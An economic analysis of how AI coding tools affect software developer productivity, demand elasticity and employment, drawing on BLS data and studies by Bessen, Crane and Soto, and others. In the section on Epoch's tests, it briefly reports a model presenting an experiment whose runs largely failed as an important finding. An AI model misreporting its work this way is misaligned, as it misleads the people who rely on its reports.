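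Interactive agents did better because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. If the model includes only their help with writing code, it underpredicts their effect on files, commits and pull requests by about two-thirds. AI that could take over more reviewing and releasing would therefore raise output much more than a further increase in coding speed would.

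The exact numbers deserve little weight, because Demirer and colleagues fitted the model, which they call highly stylised, to a handful of averages. The model also holds human effort fixed, which is unrealistic over a long period because companies can move people to wherever work piles up. Demirer recommends a similar shift in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, suggesting that companies make coding teams smaller and then put resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software. A company that followed this advice would not necessarily have fewer developers, since it might run more teams.

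### What newer models can do

The developers in the study who used agents adopted them in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models seem to raise output. Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply among its earliest users after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025.

METR tracks this progress with the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's original results, the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November 2026 with much longer tasks and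 found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

If a model had a time horizon of, say, 20 hours, a developer would save less than 20 hours on the average job of that length, because the model needs instructions and checking and fails half the time. Suppose instructing and checking take four hours, and the developer does the job by hand whenever the model fails. The average job then takes 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14 hours, so the developer gets through 43% more jobs of that kind. If instructing and checking took 10 hours, there would be no gain. Automatic tests make some software quick to check, but they don't test whether it was worth building.

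Models are weaker at judgements of that sort. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the results useful.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave models tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in an October round met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit so tight that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. They had become good enough at making basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it.

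Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard for an employee on any task. Epoch's work is research, with a lot of writing and design, so the test is only indirect evidence about software companies. But the results fit the weak-link explanation, in which people are still needed to decide what to do and to notice when the output is wrong.

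AI companies may be seeing larger gains. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, which estimates that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have recently been advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concludes that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also can't be converted into output per developer, because it measures how fast models improve, which depends on computing power and research ideas as well as software.

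### Which figure belongs in the headcount formula

In the headcount formula, A is the factor by which finished software per developer rises, averaged over all employed developers and all their working time. Lines of code measure A poorly, partly because AI tends to write wordier code. Commits and completed tasks are better measures, but they leave out much of the work before and after coding. An employer can cut headcount without losing output only if the remaining people can do that work too. Releases come closest to A among the outcomes researchers have measured at scale.

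Releases are still an imperfect measure because a small correction and a major new version both count as one. The 30% estimate is therefore too low if AI lets developers put more into each release. It is too high as an average for all developers if some don't use AI. For example, if 80% use it and gain 30%, the average gain is 24%. The study's extra weight on less active developers probably makes the estimate too high as well, while the improvement in models since 2025 makes it too low. National figures suggest a smaller effect so far. American output per developer in 2025 was only about 6% above its earlier trend, based on Bessen's growth rates.

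A gain of about 25% is therefore a fair estimate for software released with the tools of 2025, but the evidence is uncertain enough to justify trying other values in the headcount formula too. The 10% rise in releases from autocomplete is a reasonable low case, and the 50% rise in projects is a reasonable high case. If demand for software stayed fixed, employers would need 9% fewer developers in the low case and 33% fewer in the high case.

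## How demand for software responds when it gets cheaper

The main objection to the pessimistic argument is that making software cheaper could raise demand enough that employers need more developers. Suppose a company has turned down a project that would cost $100,000 to develop and bring in $90,000. If developers become 25% more productive, the same project costs $80,000, and the company has a reason to hire someone to build it. When pay is the only cost, headcount rises if there are enough projects like this to make the price elasticity of demand greater than 1.

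### The Jevons paradox

People often cite the Jevons paradox to make this objection. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and so more widely used. The paradox is that burning coal more efficiently can increase the total amount burned.

Suppose new engines do 25% more work per tonne of coal. If factories want the same amount of work as before, they burn 20% less coal. If cheaper power leads them to want 50% more work, they burn 20% more. In software, developers correspond to the coal and finished software to the engine's work. So for the paradox to hold after a 25% productivity gain, software sales have to rise by more than 25%.

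*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) gives reason to expect a large rise in demand, because lower costs make it worthwhile to build software for individual, one-off or temporary needs. The paper leaves open whether total demand would grow by more than costs fall.

The paradox does not always hold. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on using AI to evaluate work, lists conditions that can prevent it, such as little unmet demand or other costs that outweigh the saving. In software, the buyer bears many of those other costs. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 to have a scheduling system developed and another $300,000 to move its records and train its staff. Cutting the development cost by 20% lowers the total by only 5%. Even if hospitals' elasticity of demand for the whole project is 2, they commission only 11% more systems, and the number of developers working on them falls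 by 11%.

### Bessen's growth rates

Bessen offers the best-known evidence that demand has kept up with productivity so far. Bessen finds that American software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9% a year until 2022 and by 6.0% a year after that, while total software output grew by about 9.3% a year. Between 2003 and 2025, output per developer rose by about 150% as developers gained automated testing, cloud computing, open-source code and other time-saving tools, yet the number of developers kept growing. Bessen infers that demand for software is elastic and expects the pattern to continue with AI for now.

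These growth rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Bessen calculates productivity by dividing output by the number of developers, so output can grow faster than productivity only if the number of developers rises. The gap between the two rates therefore only measures employment growth and doesn't show why employment grew.

Lower prices are one possible reason. But people also bought smartphones, businesses moved online, and computers and internet connections got cheaper, all of which made software more useful at any given price. If software prices fell in line with the 3.9% annual productivity gain, each combination below would produce 9.3% annual output growth. The last column shows how an extra 25% productivity gain would change headcount under the earlier formula.

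| Price elasticity of demand | Annual growth in demand from other causes | Effect of an extra 25% gain on headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3% | −20% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | −10.6% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2% | +25% |
| 2.3 | about 0 | +34% |

Every row fits the historical growth in the number of developers, about 5% a year, equally well, but the rows imply very different effects from AI. An elasticity near zero is hard to believe, because demand would have had to grow by more than 9% a year for reasons other than falling prices. An elasticity of 0.5 or 1 is quite possible.

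The years since 2022 are a slightly better test because productivity growth sped up by about 2 percentage points. If demand is elastic, output growth should have sped up by more than that. Bessen gives only one growth rate for output, but the report's employment figures imply that the number of developers grew by about 5.5% a year after ChatGPT's release. If both series cover the same people, output must have grown by nearly 12% a year, so output growth sped up slightly more than productivity growth did.

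That gives Bessen's view some support, but three years is a short time, as Bessen acknowledges. Companies were also spending heavily on AI products, which are software too. Demand for developers can also weaken for reasons unrelated to AI tools. Among the companies in Raymond and Dillon's study that never adopted Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

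### Direct estimates of the elasticity

To measure the elasticity properly, researchers need a price change that wasn't caused by a change in demand. Enache, Friberg and Wiklander found one in 2021, when Apple adjusted the prices of purchases inside mobile games. They compared five games on Apple's platform in six European markets with the same games on Google's. A 1% price cut raised the share of players who paid for something by 1% to 4%, but didn't change how much people played.

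Ghose and Sundararajan (2006), in *Evaluating Pricing Strategy Using e-Commerce Data*, followed 330 software products on Amazon during 2005. Amazon published sales ranks instead of sales, so they estimated how many copies each rank represented. Their results imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1.8 for a bundle of Adobe programs and 1.6 for Microsoft Office Professional, although the margin of error for Office includes values below 1.

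Estimates for single products probably overstate the elasticity for software as a whole, because buyers of one product can switch to another. In the Office results, when the price of the cheaper Standard edition fell by 1%, sales of the Professional edition fell by about 2%. A price cut that mostly takes customers from a similar product creates little extra work for developers.

Studies of business spending are more relevant here, although they measure something slightly different: how readily companies substitute between technology and other inputs. Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, used data on French companies' hardware and software from 1995 to 2007 to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.39 between information technology and other inputs, so cheaper technology does little to replace those inputs. Aum and Shin (2024), in *Is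 Software Eating the World?*, separated software from other equipment in Korean companies and found an elasticity of substitution of 1.6 between software and labour.

Angrist's formula, s·e + (1 − s)·σ, can turn both results into rough price elasticities if s now stands for software's share of a company's costs. Suppose that share is 5% and e, the price elasticity of demand for the company's product, is 1. The price elasticity of demand for software is then 0.42 on the French estimate and 1.57 on the Korean one. A 25% productivity gain would reduce the number of developers by 12% on the French estimate and increase it by 14% on the Korean one.

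The Korean study has the advantage of treating software separately, while the French one combines it with hardware. But both describe how existing companies used technology before generative AI, so they provide little evidence about demand for products that nobody has invented yet. The Korean result also implies that some of the extra software companies buy replaces workers in other jobs. Aum and Shin attribute two-thirds of the decline in labour's share of Korean income between 1990 and 2018 to software. If they are right, elastic demand protects developers partly at the expense of those other workers.

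Demand may respond less in the short run. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot cut companies' quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29% after a year, so any extra software those companies wanted did not offset the labour saved. A year is a short time to plan and fund new products, and a single company's hiring is not enough to estimate the elasticity of demand across the whole market. Still, no research so far has established that this elasticity is above 1.

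### Why demand became satiated in textiles, steel and cars

Demand that is elastic now may not stay elastic. In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) studied American cotton textiles, steel and car manufacturing, where employment grew for decades under rapid automation and then fell. During the 19th century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills needed more workers.

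Bessen explains in a 2019 article for the World Economic Forum that the average adult had only one set of clothing at the start of the 19th century. By the middle of the 20th century, most people had full closets and were also using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so further price cuts added few sales. The industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Over the same period, the number of production workers in steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000.

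Bessen estimates that the price elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

A simple model explains the decline. People have many possible uses for a product, each worth a different amount to them, and they buy enough for every use that is worth more than the price. Let F(p) be the share of possible uses worth less than the price p, and let f(p) measure how many uses are worth almost exactly p. The elasticity is then

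p × f(p) / (1 − F(p)).

The numerator reflects the uses that a small price cut would add, and the denominator is the share of uses that people already buy for. When the price is high, people buy for few uses, so each addition is large relative to the denominator. As the price falls, the denominator grows and fewer valuable uses are left to add.

The easiest case to calculate is an exponential distribution of values, in which the elasticity is proportional to the price. Here is what happens to an industry that starts with an elasticity of 2 and doubles its productivity three times, with pay unchanged:

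| Output per worker | Price | Elasticity | Share of possible uses served | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 14% | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 37% | 136 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.5 | 61% | 112 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 78% | 72 |

Employment peaks when the elasticity falls to 1, and in this example nearly two-thirds of the possible uses are still unserved then. Developer jobs may therefore stop growing even when a lot of software has yet to be built, because the remaining uses may be worth so little that even a large price cut adds few of them.

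Bessen proves that several common distributions produce the same rise and fall, and fits one of them, the lognormal, to the three industries. The fit is very close, though a smooth curve can match long trends even if the model's explanation for them is wrong. The model also leaves out foreign trade and competing products. Imports pushed employment below the model's predictions in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982. The decline also depends on the distribution, because the elasticity would stay constant with a Pareto distribution, in which a few uses are worth vastly more than the rest.

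Bessen expected in 2018 that demand elasticities would change little over the next 10 or 20 years. But in his model, satiation depends on how far the price has fallen, not on how much time has passed. If AI cut the cost of software as much in ten years as earlier tools did in forty, any peak in employment would come sooner.

### What satiation would look like in software

Bessen says jobs could decline if people stopped wanting new or improved software. An early sign would be that developers release more software but people don't use more of it. The iPhone figures mentioned earlier fit this, and Eastwood reports that the GitHub study found the same pattern across four popular app stores.

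But apps are a special case, because using them takes time as well as money. AI can make an app cheaper to develop without giving anyone more hours to use it. That may also be why the players in the mobile-game study didn't play more when purchases got cheaper.

Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, accept that consumer apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention. But they argue that business software has much more room to grow because it can take over work that people now do by hand. They also point out that most software engineers work at companies outside the software industry, and that little of what those engineers build appears in app stores.

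Some figures fit their view. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, tracked installations of Postman, a commercial tool for developers, through one popular installation service for Macs. Yearly installations more than doubled between 2019 and 2026, to about 139,000, even though a free rival, Bruno, grew from almost nothing to about 76,000. If developers had already had all the tools of this kind they wanted, Bruno's growth would have reduced Postman's installations.

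Demand can also grow because users' standards rise. A developer who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay runs a product search engine that works about as well as it always has. Colleagues complain that it has got worse, because they now expect any search box to understand what they mean. Meeting that expectation takes considerably more work, even though the feature looks the same. Standards for cloth have less room to rise, which is a reason to expect demand for software to level off later than demand for cloth did.

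If companies began to run out of software worth building, the first sign would probably be in their budgets, where total spending on software would fall as prices fell. App downloads and counts of new code can't be used to tell whether this is happening.

### Whether AI can decide what to build and deliver it

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about the supply of software. They compare a developer's work to a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, designing the program and writing the code, and delivering a tested product that the developer can answer for. They argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer, but that this layer never took most of the effort. They cite a 2019 paper in which earlier estimates of the time developers spend coding ranged from 9% to 61%, and data on 6,000 Microsoft developers were consistent with those estimates.

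Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deciding is hard to automate because it means weighing user needs, market demand and what the organisation can neglect. If AI becomes good at some decision, competitors can use AI for it too, so doing so gives nobody an advantage and people move on to harder decisions. Delivery is hard to automate, they argue, because somebody has to be accountable when software fails. Even if AI became reliable enough to do without people, society could use laws and professional norms to keep people responsible.

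Malo and colleagues describe a project that illustrates the gap between writing code and delivering usable software. In autumn 2026, the developers of the Craft suite set out to recreate 12 major programs, including Photoshop, Word and Excel. Working largely with AI agents, they and outside contributors produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. According to the project's own plans, the typical program is only 50% ready for real work.

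The sandwich argument is a good one against sudden mass layoffs, but it doesn't show that jobs will grow. If deciding and delivering stay slow, they limit how cheap software can get and therefore how much headcount changes, but whether headcount rises or falls still depends on the elasticity of demand. In the earlier example, where coding takes 30 of every 100 hours, even instant coding would raise output per developer by only 43%. Headcount would then rise by 43% at an elasticity of 2 and fall by 16% at an elasticity of 0.5.

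Narayanan and Kapoor say demand for software is highly price elastic. Their evidence is that the number of American programming jobs grew from almost none around 1950 to millions today, while the amount of software grew a millionfold. This evidence has the same weakness as Bessen's growth rates, because cheaper computers and many new uses would have increased demand for software even if its price hadn't fallen.

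The best reply to the sandwich argument is that people can stay in charge of deciding and delivering while spending much less time on both. A law that requires a person to approve each release doesn't determine how many people the work takes. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the GitHub study's finding that releases rose by only 30%, but that result largely reflects 2025 tools. Demirer, one of the study's researchers, expects AI to ease some of the later bottlenecks as well. Eastwood's article suggests using AI to develop prototypes, summarise meetings and speed up approvals. Demirer makes an exception for work that depends on technical or institutional knowledge, so Narayanan and Kapoor can still make a narrower version of their claim.

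People who aren't developers can also make these decisions. Malo and colleagues argue that customers often know their own work well enough to specify a tool and check its results, while AI agents do most of the programming. They describe a physicist who supervised an agent and noticed an invalid physical calculation that many professional developers would have missed, in code that had passed its numerical tests.

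In a 2026 McKinsey survey cited by Malo and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build what it needed in-house. If employees who aren't developers do much of that building, software use could grow rapidly without creating many developer jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this. They note that people had similar hopes for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and that the hard part was always exercising skilled judgement, not learning the commands. But they concede that today's software engineers may not fill the new roles.

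Customers so far show little sign of giving up on buying software. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 77% of developers who build software for use inside their own organisations said they make small scripts, and only 19% said they were replacing a paid supplier. Packaged software grew from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, according to Malo and colleagues, while the share that companies build for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But the official figures measure in-house software by what companies pay their developers, so the in-house figure would not rise if the same staff built twice as much with AI, or if an accountant built a tool that a developer would once have made.

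## What has happened to the number of developers since 2022

The United States has more software developers than in 2022 and fewer computer programmers. In its survey of employers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,534,790 software developers in May 2022. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 1,687,890 for May 2025, an increase of 10%, or 3.2% a year. Each estimate pools three years of surveys, so the 2025 figure still includes answers from late 2022 and would partly hide any recent slowdown.

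Growth seems to have slowed. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of developers in 2025 at 1,717,800 in its occupational handbook, only 1% to 2% above the handbook's figure for 2024. It also projected that jobs for developers and software testers together would grow by 10% over ten years, down from 15% in the previous edition.

The government also surveys households, and that survey produces much higher numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* lists 2,330,000 developers in the labour force, 76,000 of them unemployed. That leaves about 2.25 million in work, a third more than employers reported. The household survey also implies that 381,000 computer programmers are in work, compared with 92,230 in the employer survey. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, but they can't account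 for a fourfold gap, so workers and employers must be describing many of the same jobs differently.

The number of programmers began falling long before AI could write code. *Employed full time*, a household-survey series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000, 387,000 in 2021 and 352,000 in 2025. The number fell by 2.7% a year up to 2021 and has fallen by 2.3% a year since. The drop looks much steeper when measured from 2022, at 17% in three years, but only because the count jumped to 422,000 that year.

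### Job postings fell much further than jobs

Advertised vacancies look far worse. American software postings on the job site Indeed peaked in February 2022 at 2.3 times their level just before the pandemic (Pallás, 2026, *Good Night, and Good Luck*). On 1 May 2026 they were at 72% of the pre-pandemic level, almost 70% below the peak (FRED, *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*).

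Employment fell far less than job postings. In computer systems design, the contracting industry where many coders work, Pallás reports that jobs peaked at 2.48 million in March 2023 and had fallen by 5%, to 2.36 million, by September 2026. Postings measure the intention to hire, and a company can cut hiring sharply without shrinking much. If a company with 100 developers loses 10 a year and usually hires 20, cutting hiring by 70%, to six, would reduce its staff by only 4% that year.

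Postings are a rough measure even of hiring, because a company may fill several positions from one advertisement or advertise a job it doesn't mean to fill. According to Pallás, the recruiting software company Greenhouse estimated that 18% to 22% of the postings on its platform were for jobs that employers didn't mean to fill.

Software job postings have recovered a little. Indeed's Hiring Lab found in mid-2026 that they had risen by almost 15% since Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen by 7%. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the increase in software postings over the year to May 2026. The recovery may not have lasted. In November, Rachitsky (2026) reported in *State of the tech job market* that demand for engineers had stalled, based partly on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide.

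### How Crane and Soto measure the slowdown

None of these counts shows how many developers there would have been without AI. Crane and Soto come closest to estimating that. They use the household survey and their wider group of coders, which covers the occupations where programming is most important. In late 2022 the group included about 5.7 million people, just over a third of them software developers.

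Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of coders was growing by about 4.9% a year, while total private employment grew by 1.3%. After the release, coder growth was about 3.9 percentage points lower, or roughly 1% a year. The coder growth rates come from fitting one trend to monthly employment before the release and another to the months since.

Part of that slowdown came from the industries that employ coders, which were themselves growing more slowly. Crane and Soto remove that part with their counterfactual, in which coders remain a constant share of each industry's workforce:

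counterfactual growth = s₁ × g₁ + s₂ × g₂ + …

Here s₁ is the share of all coders who work in industry 1, and g₁ is the growth in that industry's other staff. g excludes coders because a loss of coder jobs would otherwise lower the counterfactual too.

Suppose there are 1,000 coders, 600 at consultancies and 400 at banks. Over a year, consultancies expand their other staff by 5% and banks cut theirs by 2%. If coder numbers had changed at the same rates, their counterfactual growth would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × (−2%) = 2.2%, giving 1,022 coders. If there are actually only 1,005, something specific to coders has left 17 fewer than there would have been.

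Here are the results in percentage points a year:

| Industries | Coder growth before ChatGPT | Change in growth afterwards | Change relative to the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| More than 10% of staff are coders | 6.1 | −6.2 | −3.6 |
| All others | 3.9 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

In the industries with the most coders, over a third of the slowdown in coder employment growth disappears after adjusting for slower growth in those industries overall. In other industries, the same adjustment makes the slowdown larger, because those industries grew faster after 2022 while growth in their coder employment slowed.

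As a check, Crane and Soto repeated the analysis for the 20% of jobs least exposed to AI. Growth in those jobs did not change significantly after ChatGPT's release unless they dropped 2022 and 2023 from the data, in which case it fell by about one point, compared with 4.4 points for coders.

### The 500,000 missing jobs

A shortfall of 3% a year for three years leaves coder employment nearly 9% below the counterfactual. On a base of 5.7 million, that is about 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto give this figure for scale and warn against reading it as the number of jobs AI has eliminated.

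Employers never created most of these half a million jobs, so the estimate does not mean that half a million coders were dismissed. The 2025 figures show only 76,000 unemployed software developers. People who would have become coders mostly went into other occupations, some of which may now involve programming. A manager who uses AI to write the tools that a coder used to write is doing part of a coder's job, but official statistics still count that person as a manager. The estimate also leaves out jobs that AI creates elsewhere in the economy.

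Another reason for caution is that the 500,000 figure is too high if AI is helping software companies expand. Crane and Soto tested their method on older cases and found that it correctly detected the effect of cash machines on American bank tellers. The number of tellers stayed flat from about 1980, although it would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of bank staff. But cash machines also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Without the machines, bank staff would have grown less, so the method overstated how much the machines reduced the number of tellers.

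The shortfall is also larger than AI's measured effect on productivity would explain. In Bessen's figures, output per developer rose 6% above its earlier trend. Even if demand for software had been fixed, that rise would have reduced headcount by only about 6%. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different groups of workers, but it suggests that something besides faster work was holding down hiring.

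Employers may have slowed hiring because they expected AI to speed up work. Hiring and dismissing people is expensive, and Crane and Soto point out that a company expecting AI to replace some labour soon may stop recruiting and wait. In that case, AI caused the slowdown before it had saved much time, and hiring could pick up again if the savings turn out smaller than employers expected.

### How reliable the estimate is

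The estimate depends on which occupations count as coding. When Crane and Soto made the group about 25% smaller or larger, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Halving or doubling the group had a similar effect. They reasonably argue that a badly drawn group should give weaker results, but making the group 25% smaller meant dropping only one large occupation, so the finding is suggestive at best. Leaving out software developers, whose place in the group is the most doubtful, did not change the results much.

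The timing also doesn't fit neatly with AI as the cause. Coder employment did not fall far below the counterfactual until the middle of 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Employers may have needed that long to see what AI could do. However, a statistical test for changes in trend found them in October 2017, March 2020 and June 2022, none of which matches ChatGPT's release or the mid-2024 drop. Crane and Soto suspect the test failed to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the end of the pandemic disruption, but say their data are too noisy to settle the question.

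Before ChatGPT, coders' employment was already growing about one percentage point a year more slowly than the counterfactual, and more than two points more slowly in the industries that employ the most coders. The 3.2-point estimate is the increase in that growth gap after ChatGPT, so it assumes that coders would otherwise have kept falling behind at the earlier pace.

### Interest rates, the pandemic boom and tax

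Software job postings started falling nine months before ChatGPT was released, and had dropped by 39% by the time it came out. AI can't have caused that part of the decline, which Pallás calculates was more than half of the eventual fall.

Interest rates better explain the fall in postings. The Federal Reserve began raising rates on 16 March 2022, about two weeks after postings peaked, and took its main rate from 0.08% to 5.33% in about a year and a half. Software costs money to develop now and earns it back later, so higher rates make it less attractive. A project that will bring in $130,000 in five years is worth about $129,500 today at 0.08%, but only about $100,300 at 5.33%. If it costs $110,000 to develop, the company goes ahead at the lower rate and cancels at the higher one.

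The pandemic hiring boom ended around the same time. Crane and Soto mention that Google's and Meta's advertising revenue fell in 2022 as people spent less time online. Employment at software publishers, which had grown by more than 10% a year during the pandemic, stopped growing. An economist at Indeed told Fortune (2025) that the market for technology jobs was weak, but that other parts of the job market had cooled at a similar pace. In the GitHub Copilot study, hiring slowed even at companies that never adopted the tool.

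A change in American tax law also took effect in 2022. Companies had been able to deduct research spending, including most developers' pay, from their taxable income immediately, but now they had to spread the deduction over five years. A company that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on at least $800,000 that it had already spent. According to Crane and Soto, Cowx and colleagues found that the change reduced research spending, while Du and Li, who used more companies and a longer period, found no cut in companies' own research.

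These three causes explain the fall in postings better than they explain the shortfall in coder jobs, because the counterfactual already accounts for anything that slows hiring across a whole industry. They could still explain some of the shortfall if they affect mainly coders, and all three might. For example, a company that is short of money can cancel its new products and keep the sales and support staff for its old ones.

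The evidence is against the pandemic boom as an explanation for the shortfall in coder employment. Coder employment in late 2022 was about where its pre-pandemic trend would have put it, so employers as a group had no obvious excess of coders. The tax change should have mattered less in industries with few coders, yet the shortfall there was almost as large.

Interest rates are harder to rule out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI-exposed occupations were no more sensitive to rates than others, but Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out*, note that this does not exclude an effect of rates. They also cite a study by Tucker that attributes up to a quarter of a recent decline in young workers' employment to monetary policy. Still, rates had stopped rising well before the gap in coder employment opened in mid-2024, which fits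 AI somewhat better.

The same causes make the recovery in job postings hard to explain. It began around the time that coding agents arrived, and agents may have made developers worth hiring again. But Congress also restored the immediate tax deduction in July 2025, and nobody has separated the two effects. Fortune reports that companies that blamed layoffs on AI were also trying to look efficient to investors, so their explanations don't help much.

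### How developers could still gain 400,000 jobs

Bessen counts over 400,000 more developers in February 2026 than when ChatGPT appeared. Coders as a whole gained far fewer jobs, somewhat under 200,000. Their employment rose by about 3% in three years, when it would have risen by about 15% had the earlier growth rate continued.

Developers gained more than twice as many jobs as coders overall, a group that includes developers, possibly because the other coding occupations shrank. The number of full-time programmers alone fell by 70,000 between 2022 and 2025, and some of them are probably now counted as developers.

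The choice of month also matters. Bessen's February count of 2.5 million is much closer to the household survey than to the employer survey, and it is about 11% higher than the household average for 2025. Using that average as the endpoint, the gain since late 2022 is only about 150,000, or less than 3% a year. Developer employment may have surged around the start of 2026, which would fit the recovery in job postings, or the February figure may have been unusually high by chance, since the survey is noisy. An annual average is a safer guide, and the growth it implies is fairly close to the employer survey's 3.2% a year.

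So premise 3 is probably true of coders in the sense that there are fewer than there would have been without AI, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

### What studies that find no effect can rule out

Several other studies compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, and most find no clear difference in employment. This may mean that AI has had no effect, or that the data are too imprecise to show one. For example, an estimated 1% fall in employment with a margin of error of four percentage points is not statistically significant, but it is consistent with a fall of as much as 5%.

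Meng and Chen work out how large an effect such studies could have missed. American workers report saving about 0.36 hours for every hour they spend using AI. The benchmark assumes that employers convert all the saved time into lower employment, as the five-premise argument predicts when demand is fixed. An occupation that spends 10% of its working hours using AI would then lose about 3.6% of its jobs.

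They then re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale University, which had found no clear effect. The data were consistent with any response up to 0.39. A response of 0.36 would mean that every hour saved became a lost hour of employment, so the result cannot rule that out. Neither can a second re-estimate, based on work by Chandar, which gave an upper limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

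These studies are useful evidence against the idea that AI is already replacing workers wholesale. If each hour of AI use had removed an hour of employment, the response would be about 1, far outside both limits. But the studies are poor evidence against the more modest argument about productivity gains.

An effect of AI on total employment would be hard to detect because most people still use AI for only a small part of their work, between 4% and 6% of working hours from late 2024 to mid-2026. Even if employers had turned all the productivity gains into job cuts, total employment would have fallen by only about 2%. In a third comparison, covering 686 occupations, Meng and Chen calculate that the margin of error would have to shrink by 51% to 64% to rule out the benchmark. Since precision improves with the square root of the sample size, that would take roughly four to eight times as much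 data.

Developers use AI much more than most workers. If we assume they do 30% of their work with it, turning all the time saved into job cuts would reduce their employment by about 10%. That is close to the 9% shortfall among coders, so finding no effect across the whole economy does not contradict Crane and Soto.

Meng and Chen's results depend on the strong assumptions that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation, and that the time people spend using AI is proportional to a measure of how exposed their tasks are. They also made some choices about method after seeing the results. Different choices might have reversed the conclusion, because the limits are close to the benchmark (0.39 compared with 0.36).

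### Evidence from other countries

Good evidence from outside the United States is scarce. Indeed Hiring Lab finds that software's share of all job postings has been rising since early 2025 in most of the large, developed economies it examined, though not in Germany or France. American tax law can't explain a recovery in several countries. But a rising share is weaker evidence of a recovery than a rising number of postings, because the share can rise when other postings fall.

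The most useful study of employment comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found that the use of generative AI had little effect on workers' pay or employment, as Crane and Soto report. Employment did fall among young Danish workers, but Meng and Chen note that the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. If AI had caused the decline by saving time, those workplaces should have had the largest falls. The finding is weaker evidence against an AI effect if employers cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, since they could do that without encouraging staff to use it.

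## How AI adoption changes hiring of junior and senior developers

National employment figures mix the effect of AI with the effects of other economic changes since 2022. A cleaner test compares companies in the same economy that got an AI coding tool at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon used companies' contracts with GitHub to make this comparison. Their results suggest that the tool mainly reduced hiring of junior engineers for jobs that consist largely of coding.

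### How contract dates isolate the effect of Copilot

The 5,414 companies in the study were paying GitHub to manage their code before it launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023. Together they employed 45 million people worldwide, including about 38% of the US programming workforce.

At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve a new tool, and getting them together takes time. GitHub's customers already bring these people together for a regular contract review, usually once a year, so the review is the easiest time to add Copilot. Each company had agreed its review schedule before Copilot went on sale. A company with a review in February 2023 therefore got an easy chance to buy Copilot months before one with a review in October, regardless of their hiring plans.

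Raymond and Dillon compared companies that had reached their review with companies still waiting for theirs in the same month. A tech industry slump would affect both groups, so it should cancel out. The review dates were not perfectly random, because GitHub's salespeople had signed many of their largest customers early in the year. But allowing for different hiring trends by company size and industry barely changed the results.

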